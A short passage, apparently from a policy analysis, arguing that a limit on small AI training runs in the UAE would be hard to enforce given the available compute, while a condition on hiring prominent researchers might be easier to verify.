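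Inspectors would also struggle to enforce a limit on small training runs. About 1,000 H100s could repeat the main training of K2 Horizon, the UAE's best model, in two months, and the first phase of Stargate UAE will have about 250 times as much computing power. A well-known researcher who has moved to Abu Dhabi is much harder to hide than a small training run, so the condition on hiring might be easier to enforce than the one on training.
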